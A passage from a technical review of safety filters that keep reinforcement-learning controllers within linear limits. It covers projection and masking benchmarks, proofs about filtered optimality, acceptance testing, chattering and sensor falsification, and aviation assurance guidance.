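| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–10.5 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6–3.7 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.4–12.5 |

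The plain in-policy version did worst on three of the four tasks, partly because several of its runs never converged. This fits the theory, since the projection always removes part of the gradient, while an imperfect critic may preserve some of it. With a remedy, one of the in-policy versions matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task in Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests. The penalty critic did better than the simpler distance term where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide, but worse in the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles.

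This advantage is less certain than it looks from the means. Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results makes every version that has a weight look better than it is. Returns also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 in the navigation task. The result applies only to TD3. With A2C, the plain versions are the same, and Markgraf and colleagues also treat the reward penalty and the penalty critic as equivalent.

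Most of the additional time goes into differentiating the projection. The navigation task needs the least computation because its safe action set is available directly, whereas the other tasks require deriving it from a set of safe states. For most projects it makes sense to start with the filter in the environment, try a small penalty, and move the filter into the policy only if the likely improvement justifies several times the computation.

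### Replacement, projection and masking

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues compared filters that correct a learning agent's actions in different ways. They used a pendulum and a planar quadrotor, ten random seeds, and five algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, and a continuous and a discrete version of PPO. All the filters used the same robust control invariant set. No filtered agent broke a limit, while the unfiltered agents still did so after training had converged.

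On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it needed fewer interventions. Although projection changes each action as little as possible, Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting an action onto the edge of the safe action set often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Coasting at p = 4 also leaves the cart with few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors also made some projection problems infeasible.

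The benchmark also varied what the agent recorded after an intervention. Recording the executed action instead of the proposal improved training under projection but worsened it under replacement. The harm was greatest for PPO, because PPO is designed to train on data from its current policy, and a random replacement may be an action that the policy would rarely choose. The best results came from recording the proposal and lowering the reward, and even a constant penalty improved training.

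#### Masks for convex sets

Masking restricts the agent to safe actions. In 2023, continuous masks worked well only if the safe action set was close to a box. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues extended the method to other convex sets and compared three versions, including the ray mask, which scales every action towards the centre of the safe set.

The generator mask uses a safe action set stored as a zonotope, c + Gξ. The agent chooses the weights ξ, each between −1 and 1, and one matrix multiplication turns them into an action. At p = 4 and v = 4, the cart's safe actions run from −2 to 0, so c is −1, the only generator is 1, and ξ = 0.5 gives an acceleration of −0.5. The number of generators must stay fixed because the network's output size can't change during training.

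The distributional mask works on policies that draw their actions from a probability distribution. It sets the probability to zero outside the safe set, then uses a random walk inside the set to sample from the remaining distribution.

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO with each mask, using ten random seeds. In the Seeker task, a point robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In two quadrotor tasks, the agent must hold a position. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a limit on the combined output of its six motors. The table gives mean returns and, for Walker2D, computing time relative to plain PPO.

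| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D | Time, Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 2.5 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | +19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 1.6 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run | about 170 |

Masking clearly beat replacement in Seeker and Walker2D, but the two were about equal on the quadrotor tasks, so the 2023 ranking doesn't hold in general. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking works better when safe actions make up a large enough share of all actions. Safe actions filled about 70% of the action space in Seeker but only 25–28% in the quadrotor tasks. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern, since its permitted actions fill only about 8% of the box of possible actions.

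Plain PPO's score in Walker2D is a poor measure of PPO's performance, because the episode ended as soon as an action exceeded the power limit. When the limit was not enforced, PPO did slightly better than the ray mask but exceeded the limit almost all the time. The masked scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask. The generator mask was at a disadvantage because its zonotope had 36 generators, so the agent had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors. In early tests with 12 generators, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

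Masks lose less of the learning signal than projection does. Walter and colleagues prove that the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank, so the gradient isn't lost completely in any direction. But the gradient along the ray shrinks by the same factor as the action. For the cart accelerating at p = 4 and v = 4, this factor is one third, and it gets smaller as the safe set narrows. One fix they propose is to ignore the mask when computing the gradient. This works if the best action is safe, but otherwise the policy settles where the line from the centre to that action crosses the boundary, which is generally not the best safe action.

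### Truncated action distributions

The first version of the distributional mask, from 2024, was slow and its gradient was wrong. Cutting off part of a distribution makes the remaining actions more likely. The training formula has to account for this, but the first version left the correction out because it was hard to compute.

The cart shows how much this can matter. Suppose its policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the safe actions run from −2 to 0. Only 2.3% of the distribution lies in the safe range, and samples from that part average about −0.19. Suppose the agent draws −0.1 and the result is better than expected. Because −0.1 is above the average safe sample, training should raise the mean slightly to make such actions more common. The correct gradient with respect to the mean is about +0.35. Without the correction,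 it is −4.4, which would lower the mean sharply.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, compute the correction exactly if the safe set is a box. For a polytope, they approximate it using the largest box inside the polytope, the smallest box around it, or a weighted mix of both. The boxes affect only the gradient, and the actions still come from the polytope, so an inaccurate box can slow learning but can't produce an unsafe action.

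To speed up sampling, the algorithm first draws actions from the full distribution and keeps the first safe one, which is quick if most of the distribution is safe. After a fixed number of failures, 100 in the timing test, it switches to the slower random walk to avoid very long waits when safe actions are rare.

Experiments tested the new method with PPO and SAC on navigation in two and three dimensions and on the planar quadrotor, with ten runs per algorithm. In both navigation tasks, agents with the correction clearly outperformed those without it, which learned little or nothing. The quadrotor results were mixed. The uncorrected version did slightly better than the approximations with PPO and polytopes, but the exact correction was clearly better with boxes.

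More accurate approximations did not always give better policies. In a separate test on 6,000 random distributions, the weighted mix had the smallest typical error. Yet the outer box, the least accurate option in three or more dimensions, often led to the highest returns. According to the paper, this is probably because the inner box can contain so little probability that the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

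### Does filtering lower the final performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not limit how good a policy can become, as many researchers have assumed it does. An agent that learns the best policy in the filtered environment and then runs with the same filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

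The filter leaves safe actions alone, so every safe policy is still available to the agent and earns what it would have earned without the filter. Only safe actions reach the machine, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe one. The two optima are therefore equal, whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one. For the cart, projection and full braking allow the same best policy, although one may be easier to learn with.

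#### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that prevents every failure and intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest control invariant set. Few real filters meet this condition. With the simplified six-sided polytope, for example, the cart has to start braking much earlier than with the largest set, so any policy that benefits from arriving quickly loses time that training cannot recover. A disturbance set W that exaggerates the real disturbances has the same effect, as does a barrier condition that forbids some safe actions to make the motion smoother.

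The ray mask doesn't meet the definition either, because it changes safe actions. But the agent can still produce every safe action by proposing a suitable action to the mask, which is enough for the argument about the optimum to hold. Markgraf and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove that filtering in the environment and filtering in the policy have the same optimum.

The filter must also respond the same way whenever the state and proposed action are the same. A predictive filter that sometimes follows a stored plan breaks this rule unless the designer includes the plan in the state.

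The theorem guarantees that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on filtered ones. It gives no rate of convergence, and deep reinforcement learning often has no convergence guarantee even on ordinary problems. The poor results of TD3 with a plain projection layer therefore don't contradict the theorem. A good policy exists in the filtered environment, but aliasing can keep the agent from finding it.

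#### The experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmark tasks. In one task, the car drives to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall. They trained SAC using five random seeds, with two filters whose fallback policy was also learned.

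The first filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It reduced violations compared with two unfiltered baselines but did not eliminate them, because the network made errors. The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. There were no violations in either task with this filter. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the baselines' final returns. On the circle, the second filter also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

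These results support the theorem, but under favourable conditions. The second filter could predict the car's motion with the simulator, an advantage no filter has on a real machine. The baselines also had safety constraints. One had a budget for violations, and the other's episodes ended at the first violation.

### Removing the filter after training

*CBF-RL* (2025) uses a filter during training but not at deployment. In simulation, a control barrier function corrects the agent's actions, and an additional reward term encourages the agent to satisfy the barrier condition by itself. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot running the trained policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Running without the filter saves computation on the robot and avoids the abrupt corrections that occur when a policy and a filter disagree.

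But removing the filter also removes the guarantee, which came from checking every action. A network that has learned from checked actions may still propose an unsafe one in a state it has rarely or never seen. The proof by Oh and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it requires the same filter at deployment.

The reward term matters because filtered training alone gives the agent little reason to propose safe actions. If the filter turns both +2 and 0 into 0, the agent gets the same reward whichever it proposes. After training, the plain environment version that Markgraf and colleagues tested on the quadrotor needed 194 corrections per test episode. If the filter were removed from such a policy, nearly all of the proposals it had been correcting would reach the machine.

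Penalties can reduce this dependence, but they sometimes lower the return. In the building energy task with w = 1, the filter made no corrections in any test of the trained TD3 policies, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The tests covered 70 episodes (seven policies on ten seeds each). If these episodes are treated as independent, the true share of episodes needing a correction could still be as high as about 4% (at 95% confidence). A good test record without the filter therefore suggests that interventions will be rare, but it doesn't justify removing the filter when the constraint is hard.

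### Networks that satisfy the limits by construction

Some networks have an output layer that can only produce points in a given polytope. The vertex networks of Zheng and colleagues output a weighted average of the polytope's vertices. The battery polytope has five vertices, so the network produces five weights to set two motor powers. If a softmax function generates the weights, they are all positive, so the action can approach the boundary but never reach it. This reduces performance only slightly. A greater problem is that polytopes in high dimensions can have a very large number of vertices.

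*RAYEN* (2023) works with the inequalities instead. It starts from a point inside the polytope, and the network outputs a direction and a distance. If the step would cross the boundary, the layer shortens it. For example, if the two motors start at (1, 1) and the network outputs a step of (1, 1), the full step would lead to (2, 2). The step reaches the limit set by the battery row halfway, so the layer outputs (1.5, 1.5). Finding the permitted length takes one division per row, with no optimisation at runtime. But steps of (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 1) end at the same point, so aliasing returns along the ray. If the polytope moves with the state, as a safe action set does, the layer also needs a new interior point for each state.

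*Pinet* (2026), also written Πnet, uses an actual projection as its output layer. An operator-splitting method computes the projection, and implicit differentiation gives the gradient without backpropagating through the solver's iterations. The layer can process many problems in parallel on a graphics processor. Markgraf and colleagues expect advances of this kind to reduce the long training times of in-policy filters. A faster layer would still have the aliasing problem, because the derivative of an exact projection doesn't depend on how quickly it is computed.

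#### Limits on what the policy does to the state

*POLICEd RL* (2024) aims to enforce limits on the state. It places a buffer region in front of a limit and forces the policy network to be affine there, so its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. If the buffer is a polytope, checking its vertices is then enough to cover the whole region.

In the cart example, the speed limit is 5 m/s, and the buffer covers all speeds from 4 to 5 m/s at every position on the track. The buffer is a rectangle, and if the policy's acceleration is zero or negative at all four corners, it is zero or negative throughout. The speed changes by at most 1 m/s per step, so the cart can't skip over the buffer and never exceeds 5 m/s, even without a filter running on the machine.

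The argument works because acceleration directly changes speed. It doesn't apply to the wall, because acceleration affects position mainly through speed, and a cart that enters a narrow buffer at 5 m/s can't stop in time. For a nonlinear machine, the designer also needs a bound on how far its behaviour in the buffer differs from an affine model.

#### Generative models

Some robots plan with generative models, which turn random noise into a complete trajectory through many small steps. Projecting the trajectory onto the permitted set after every step is a simple way to enforce limits, but the early trajectories are mostly noise, and forcing them to satisfy the limits can push the process away from good ones. *HardFlow* (2026) requires only the final trajectory to satisfy the limits. It treats the steps as a control problem and searches for small corrections that bring the final trajectory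 into the permitted set while keeping it close to what the model would have generated.

A trajectory that satisfies every row can still end in a state such as p = 8 and v = 4, from which the cart can't stop before the wall. As with a predictive safety filter, the designer can prevent this by requiring the trajectory to end in a control invariant set. The machine must also follow the plan closely enough, and no output layer can ensure that it does.

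## Testing the enforced system and recognising its failures

Every proof behind a safety filter is conditional. With the robust set, the cart satisfies every row at every sample if it starts in the set, the model's error stays within W, the filter's state estimate is accurate enough, and a safe action reaches the motor on time. Whoever accepts or rejects the system should therefore spend most of their effort checking these conditions.

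| Condition | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rows express the real requirements | Trace every requirement to a row and every row to a requirement | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| The set is control invariant | Check it with separately written software | Nothing, if the model and W are right |
| The model's error stays within W | Compare predictions with recorded motion | Conditions missing from the recordings |
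| The state estimate is accurate | Compare it with an independent instrument | Faults common to both instruments |
| A safe action reaches the motor on time | Measure timing on the real hardware and follow the command to the motor | Rare delays and other command paths |

### An acceptance test

The row audit comes first because later tests compare the machine's behaviour with those rows and can't reveal a missing one. The tester should rewrite the inequalities from the requirement documents, without looking at the code, and then compare the two versions.

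For a linear model, the tester can verify invariance by checking only the polytope's vertices. At each vertex, the tester solves a linear program to find a permitted action that keeps the next state in the set. If every vertex has such an action, so does every other state in the set, by the same blending argument as for barrier rows. For a robust set, the action chosen at each vertex must work for every vertex of W. The cart's nominal polytope has 14 vertices. From the vertex p = 5, v = 4.5, full braking takes the cart to the next vertex, p = 7, v = 3.5, so the test passes with no margin.

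When a large polytope has too many vertices to list, the tester can fix a linear controller and solve one linear program per row to find the row's largest value at the next state. If all the maxima stay within their limits, the set is invariant under that controller. If any maximum exceeds its limit, that controller doesn't keep the set invariant, but another might.

Tests on the machine or in simulation should also start at the vertices and facets. Suppose the brakes deliver 1.98 m/s² instead of 2. From p = 5 and v = 4.5, the cart leaves the safe set in a single step. Random starting states from the whole polytope can easily miss this fault, because the polytope covers 110 m of track, from p = −100 to p = 10, and the fault shows up in a single step only from strips at most 2.25 cm wide along the sloping facets. About one random state in 10,000 lies in these strips. The controller in these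 tests should propose the worst action it can, such as constant acceleration towards the wall, since the guarantee should hold for any controller.

Random disturbances are too mild for the same reason. Over five steps, an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² that always points towards the wall moves the cart 1.56 m closer to it. If the error varies randomly between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation of the displacement is only 0.46 m. To find the worst sequence for a given row, the tester calculates how a disturbance at each step affects that row later, then picks the vertex of W for each step that raises the row's value most. The worst sequence can change sign from step to step if the machine oscillates.

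The tester should then force the filter's computation to fail, for example by delaying the solver, adding contradictory rows or withholding a sensor reading. The filter passes if it sends its fallback command before the deadline and the log records the event. These tests should include states such as p = 6, v = 4, where the system cannot safely go even one step without braking.

Passing many random runs is useful but limited evidence. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence).

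During all these tests, the filter should log the estimated state, the proposed and executed actions, the active rows, any use of slack variables, the solver's status and the computing time. In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets similar objectives for machine learning in aircraft. It asks applicants to identify the data they need to record for continuous safety assessment, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. It also asks for systems that can monitor whether their inputs and outputs stay within specified boundaries.

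### Sticking at the boundary

A filter can keep a machine safe and still stop it from finishing its task. Suppose a vehicle controls its velocity directly and has to reach the point x = 3, y = 0. The square pillar from earlier, which spans −1 to 1 in both x and y, lies in the way. The controller commands the velocity (3 − x, −y), which points straight at the target. When the vehicle reaches the pillar's left face, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the pillar. The remaining part, −y, moves the vehicle along the face to the middle, where y = 0 and the filtered velocity is therefore zero. The vehicle stays there, although the controller still commands it to move towards the target.

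Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. This one is stable because nearby paths lead to it, so small disturbances won't free the machine. An unstable one, which nearby paths lead away from, rarely causes more than a delay. The visible sign is that the machine barely moves while the filter keeps cancelling a nonzero command.

In this example, a different controller solves the problem. Its velocity, (3 − x, −y + 0.5(3 − x)), also leads the vehicle to the target when there is no pillar. At the pillar's left face, the sideways part of this velocity is 2 − y, which is positive along the whole face, so the vehicle slides past the upper corner and continues to the target.

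#### What the linear theory shows

*Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) studies where these points can occur when several limits apply at once. The filter works in continuous time and corrects a linear controller that would otherwise bring the state to the origin. Each row's slack s, the room left before its limit, must satisfy ds/dt ≥ −αs.

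When a row makes the filter intervene, this condition holds with equality, so ds/dt = −αs. At a resting point, ds/dt = 0, so s = 0. Any resting point that the filter creates must therefore lie on the limits active there.

The same equation shows that the state approaches the active limits exponentially at the rate α, so any instability can only develop along the boundary. Changing α affects how fast the machine approaches the boundary, but not where the resting points are or whether motion along the boundary is stable. To remove a resting point, a designer has to change the controller or the weights the filter uses to measure corrections.

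Motion along the boundary can also grow without limit. One of Mousavi and colleagues' examples has two state variables and one action:

dx₁/dt = 2x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = x₁ + u

The only limits are −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. When x₂ = −1 and x₁ is positive, the controller's own action would push x₂ below its limit, so the filter replaces it with u = −x₁. This keeps x₂ constant, but x₁ grows as eᵗ. If x₁ starts at 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten time units, even though the system never breaks a limit. Such growth can't happen in a bounded safe set, which is another reason to limit every state variable.

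A designer can check for these problems before operation. Each combination of active rows gives the filtered system its own linear equations, and solving them shows whether a resting point exists in the region where that combination applies. With 14 rows and two actions, there are at most 106 combinations to check. A stronger test is to solve a set of matrix inequalities for a single positive definite matrix P that makes xᵀPx decrease in every combination. If such a P exists, the origin is the only resting point, and the system converges to it from every safe state. If none exists, the test is inconclusive, since Mousavi and colleagues give an example that fails it but always converges.

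The analysis assumes an exact linear model, a filter that always finds an action, and active rows whose effects on the action are independent. The action must also affect every row immediately. The cart's row p ≤ 10 doesn't meet this last condition, because in continuous time acceleration changes the position only through the speed.

#### Tuning the controller and filter together

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tune the controller's gains, the filter's weights and α together, rather than checking a finished design. Their algorithm simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting states, measures how far each run stays from the target, and changes the parameters in the direction that reduces this distance. Every update keeps the unfiltered controller stable if it was stable at the start, so a designer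 can stop the training at any time.

They tested the method on a point that moves in a plane and controls its velocity directly:

| Safe region | Undesired resting points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | 2, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside one round obstacle | 1, stable | Apparently 1, unstable |
| Among five elliptical obstacles in a box | 4, three of them stable | Some, all unstable |

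The disc shows that even a convex region without obstacles can have undesired resting points. With a single round obstacle, no linear controller can remove them all, and the best possible result is to leave one, which is unstable. After training, all the sampled runs reached the target, but this doesn't prove that runs from every starting state would. The algorithm also hasn't been shown to work for more complicated machines, and Chen and colleagues leave general nonlinear systems to future work.

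A simpler safeguard is for the filter to notify the route planner if the machine has hardly moved for several seconds despite a nonzero proposed action. The planner can then choose an intermediate target to one side of the obstacle.

### Chattering

Chattering is rapid switching between commands near a limit. It wears out motors and brakes, and it can happen without any violation. Suppose the cart's controller always proposes +2, and a careless designer has chosen a fallback that always commands −2, even when the cart has stopped. The cart then repeats these four steps every two seconds:

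| Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Proposal of +2 | Acceleration sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.50 | 0 | accepted | 2 |
| 9.75 | 1 | rejected | −2 |
| 10.00 | 0 | rejected | −2 |
| 9.75 | −1 | accepted | 2 |

This cycle ends if the fallback holds the cart still once it has stopped. Other machines may need hysteresis, where the filter returns control only after the state has moved some distance back inside the safe set.

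Projection changes the action more gradually. In the linear systems that Mousavi and colleagues study, the corrected action is a continuous function of the state, so it doesn't jump when a different row becomes active. Sensor noise can still make it oscillate. When the cart is stationary at the wall, the strictest row is a ≤ 8(10 − p − 0.5v), which multiplies any position error by eight. If the measured position fluctuates between 9.9 and 10.1 m, the upper limit on acceleration fluctuates between 0.8 and −0.8 m/s².

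With a barrier condition, the factor 8 becomes 8γ. At γ = 0.25, the same noise changes the limit by only 0.2 m/s² in either direction. Filtering the measurements also helps, but it adds delay that the safe set has to account for. Rate limits on the action also smooth the motion, provided the designer includes them when computing the safe set. Adding them afterwards could prevent the cart from braking in time.

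Chattering appears in the log as frequent changes in the sign of the correction or in the list of active rows. The tester should include realistic sensor noise when checking for it, since a simulation with perfect measurements may not show it.

### Nearly constant intervention

If the filter changes almost every action, the controller may have a target outside the limits, or it may have learned to rely on the filter during training. The limits may also be too strict because W is too large, the safe set is too small, or someone has entered a number in the wrong units.

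The tester can replay each intervention offline to determine whether the controller or an overly cautious filter caused it. In each replay, the tester searches for a plan that would have kept the machine safe after the rejected action. If no such plan exists, the intervention was necessary and the controller needs work. Otherwise, the filter was too cautious.

With the cart's simplified six-sided set, for example, when p = 1 and v = 4, the filter requires the cart to brake at 0.7 m/s² or more, even though it is 9 m from the wall and needs only 4 m to stop. The designer should fix this by computing a larger set rather than retraining the controller.

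*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) builds a similar check into the filter itself. The filter predicts the state after the proposed action and draws many random sequences of later actions from there. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter accepts the proposal and stores the best sequence as a backup. Otherwise it follows the previous backup.

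A filter is called ε-restrictive if it intervenes only when a randomly drawn sequence has at most probability ε of being safe. If more than 1% of the sequences were safe, the chance that 688 independent draws would all be unsafe would be below 0.1%. A filter that intervenes after 688 unsafe draws has therefore probably not missed many safe options.

This measure depends on how the filter samples the sequences. If the filter rarely searches the region containing the only safe route, it can satisfy the bound and still intervene unnecessarily. Park and colleagues use a sampling method that spreads candidate sequences over several separate routes, such as the left and right sides of an obstacle. Missing a route reduces performance but not safety, as long as the model is exact, the filter accepts the first proposal, and every stored sequence ends in a known control invariant set.

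The tester should record both the size and frequency of corrections. Frequent tiny corrections may only reflect solver tolerances, whereas a few large ones can reveal situations the controller can't handle. An intervention rate that rises after deployment suggests that the machine, its surroundings or the controller has changed.

### False measurements and altered filters

A filter can only guarantee that an action is safe for the state it receives. At p = 6 and v = 4, the cart has to brake fully, but if someone falsifies the position measurement to 4 m, the filter lets the cart coast towards the wall. The log may show nothing unusual, because every action was safe for the reported state.

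The guarantee also fails if someone alters the entries of H or h, or sends commands to the motor without going through the filter, which could happen over a maintenance connection left active after installation. Ordinary security measures can protect against both problems: the filter can keep H and h in write-protected memory and verify their digital signature when it starts, and the motor can reject commands that do not come from the filter. The tester changes one entry of H or h in a test copy and confirms that the filter does not start. Comparing the commands the motor receives with those in the filter's log can reveal whether any bypassed the filter.

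#### Detecting and tolerating false readings

The simplest detector compares each measurement with the model's prediction from the previous step. If the difference is larger than the disturbance and normal sensor error could cause, the filter raises an alarm and switches to a fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. This would catch a sudden 2 m jump in the cart's measured position.

A check that compares consecutive position readings with the model can miss a slow drift. If the position sensor is accurate to 0.1 m, two consecutive readings can disagree with the model by at least 0.2 m without any fault, so the alarm threshold must be at least that high. A false shift that grows by 5 cm per step stays below this threshold but reaches 2 m after 20 seconds. Adding up the differences over time makes such a drift easier to detect, though small errors in the measured speed also add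 up.

Redundant sensors help more. With three position sensors, the filter can use the middle reading. If one reading is false, the middle one is still no further from the truth than the worse of the two correct ones. To tolerate s false readings this way, the machine needs 2s + 1 sensors. The sensors should work on different principles and use separate connections, so that a single attack can't affect them all.

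If the falsification of a reading is bounded, the filter can treat it as measurement error. Suppose the reported position can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, while the speed and the model are exact. Near the wall, the filter maintains an upper bound on the position. At each step, this bound is the smaller of the new reading plus 0.5 m and the bound predicted from the previous step. The true position can't exceed this bound, so an action that is safe at the bound is also safe at the true position. However, the cart may stop up to 1 m before the wall. If the falsification exceeds 0.5 m, the guarantee no longer holds.

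EASA's 2024 concept paper asks applicants to identify information security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning and its data. They must document how they will reduce these risks and verify that their measures work. EUROCAE's working group WG-114, which prepares aviation standards for artificial intelligence, plans a separate report on information security.

### Runtime assurance

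Safety engineers have long used simple, trusted components to supervise complex ones. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple, trusted controller, and decision logic that switches to the simple one before the machine leaves the region from which it can recover. A filter that replaces unsafe actions with a fallback follows this design. Projection extends the design by correcting the untrusted controller's action instead of discarding it.

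Runtime assurance is the general name for this approach in aviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) defines an architecture for using it with functions that developers have not built to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which relies on evidence about how developers specified, built and tested the function. The standard also includes requirements for determining the safe boundaries. It replaced a 2017 edition and is still active.

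ASTM requires the supervising components to meet design assurance, which is a reason to keep the trusted part of a polytope filter small. A membership test and a simple fallback need only a few lines of code, while a quadratic program solver is much more complex. If the trusted code rechecks every solver output and always has a fallback ready, a solver error can reduce performance but can't send an unsafe action to the machine. The model, the safe set and the state estimate still need strong evidence, because the recheck also relies on them.

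### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Aviation authorities are still working out what evidence they should require for machine learning. FAA's *Technical Discipline* page, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. EASA's most detailed published guidance covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them under human oversight. These are the main documents as of early December 2026:

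| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance on assistance and human–AI cooperation |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of 10 November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI |
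| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning |
| Reinforcement learning supplement to ED-324 | Draft, due on 30 June 2027 | Considerations and gaps in the main standard |

Issue 02 limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation assigns assurance levels by how severe the consequences of a failure would be, with A as the highest for airborne systems. EASA will initially not accept machine learning components that contain items at level A or B, and it does not allow developers to lower the level of items within such components. A developer who wants to argue that a filter reduces the evidence needed about a neural network should therefore discuss this with the agency early. EASA (2026) recommends early, non-binding technical discussions between authorities and applicants.

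The proposed Issue 03 is more relevant to learned controllers. EASA (2026) explains that it covers operations where the human user may be remote or absent, so there may be no one to take over when a filter fails. The 2025 proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and is meant to provide a general framework. In *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, Bailey (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

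The industry standard has taken longer than expected. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication, six months earlier than the current date. Developers of controllers trained by reinforcement learning will wait longer for the supplement on their methods.

The seven principles of the US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety include using existing civil aviation processes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, examines runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk. It concludes that safety assurance and certification still need significant advances, and it recommends standards specific to AI.

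American researchers are also studying the most critical applications, which EASA initially excludes. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a learned system at the highest assurance level. The report states that it is not FAA policy, so a developer can't rely on it for approval.

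## Where linear-constraint enforcement has been used on machines

Chemical plants have run under linear limits for decades, usually with a single optimiser that chooses the actions and keeps them within the limits. Filters that correct a separate, learned controller are newer, and most of the evidence for them comes from simulations and laboratory rigs. One trial of reinforcement learning did run on commercial cooling systems, but only some of its limits were guaranteed to hold.

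### Process plants

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Its controller adjusts flows and heating while keeping valve positions, temperatures and pressures within limits, most of which need only one row each. In *MPC*, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou call linear model predictive control (MPC) the process industry's technology of choice for constrained problems with many variables. Badgwell and Qin, in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, find that MPC is most widely accepted in refineries and chemical plants. They present the basic algorithm as three optimisation problems solved in sequence. Typically, the first estimates the current state, the second picks the most profitable steady operating point within the limits, and the third plans how to get there. The optimiser then sends target values, called setpoints, to simpler controllers that move the valves.

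The evidence here comes from routine operation. Qin and Badgwell's 1997 survey covers industrial applications of linear MPC up to 1995. Decades of use don't show that the limits always held, because designers often soften limits on temperatures and pressures so that the optimiser can always find a solution. Plants also normally have a separate emergency shutdown system, so if a plant has no accidents, that is partly because of this system.

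### Engines

*Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018) describes a linear MPC system that General Motors scheduled for production from 2018. The system coordinates the throttle, the camshafts and the wastegate, a valve that regulates the turbocharger, to deliver the torque the driver asks for. At every sampling instant, it solves an optimisation problem with limits on both the commands and the engine's outputs. An engine is too nonlinear for a single linear model, so the system switches between several, each fitted to data from real engines, as operating conditions change. General Motors and its partner ODYS validated the software in production engine control units, which is better evidence that the method is practical than solve times on a desktop computer.

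Engine limits are not always linear to begin with. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2018), in *Real-time optimization and model predictive control for aerospace and automotive applications*, show how to handle one such case at idle, when the engine must not slow down so much that it stalls. The controller can let in more air, which takes effect slowly, or change the spark timing, which acts much faster. The torque is roughly κM, where M is the torque the air could produce with ideal spark timing and κ is the fraction the actual timing delivers. A product of two variables isn't linear, so the model assumes a fixed value of κ and treats the spark's effect on torque as a new command u. The limits on the spark become

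δ₁M ≤ u ≤ δ₂M

which is linear in M and u together. Suppose the spark normally delivers 85% of M and may vary between 70% and 100%. Then u must lie between −0.15M and 0.15M, which is ±6 Nm when M is 40 Nm. The software afterwards converts u back into a spark angle.

Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky also explain why it is hard to run optimisation in a vehicle. Car processors have to work at temperatures from −40 °C to 50 °C, and manufacturers rarely choose a processor to suit one controller. Computing times must also be predictable, which restricts features that make desktop computers fast, such as caches.

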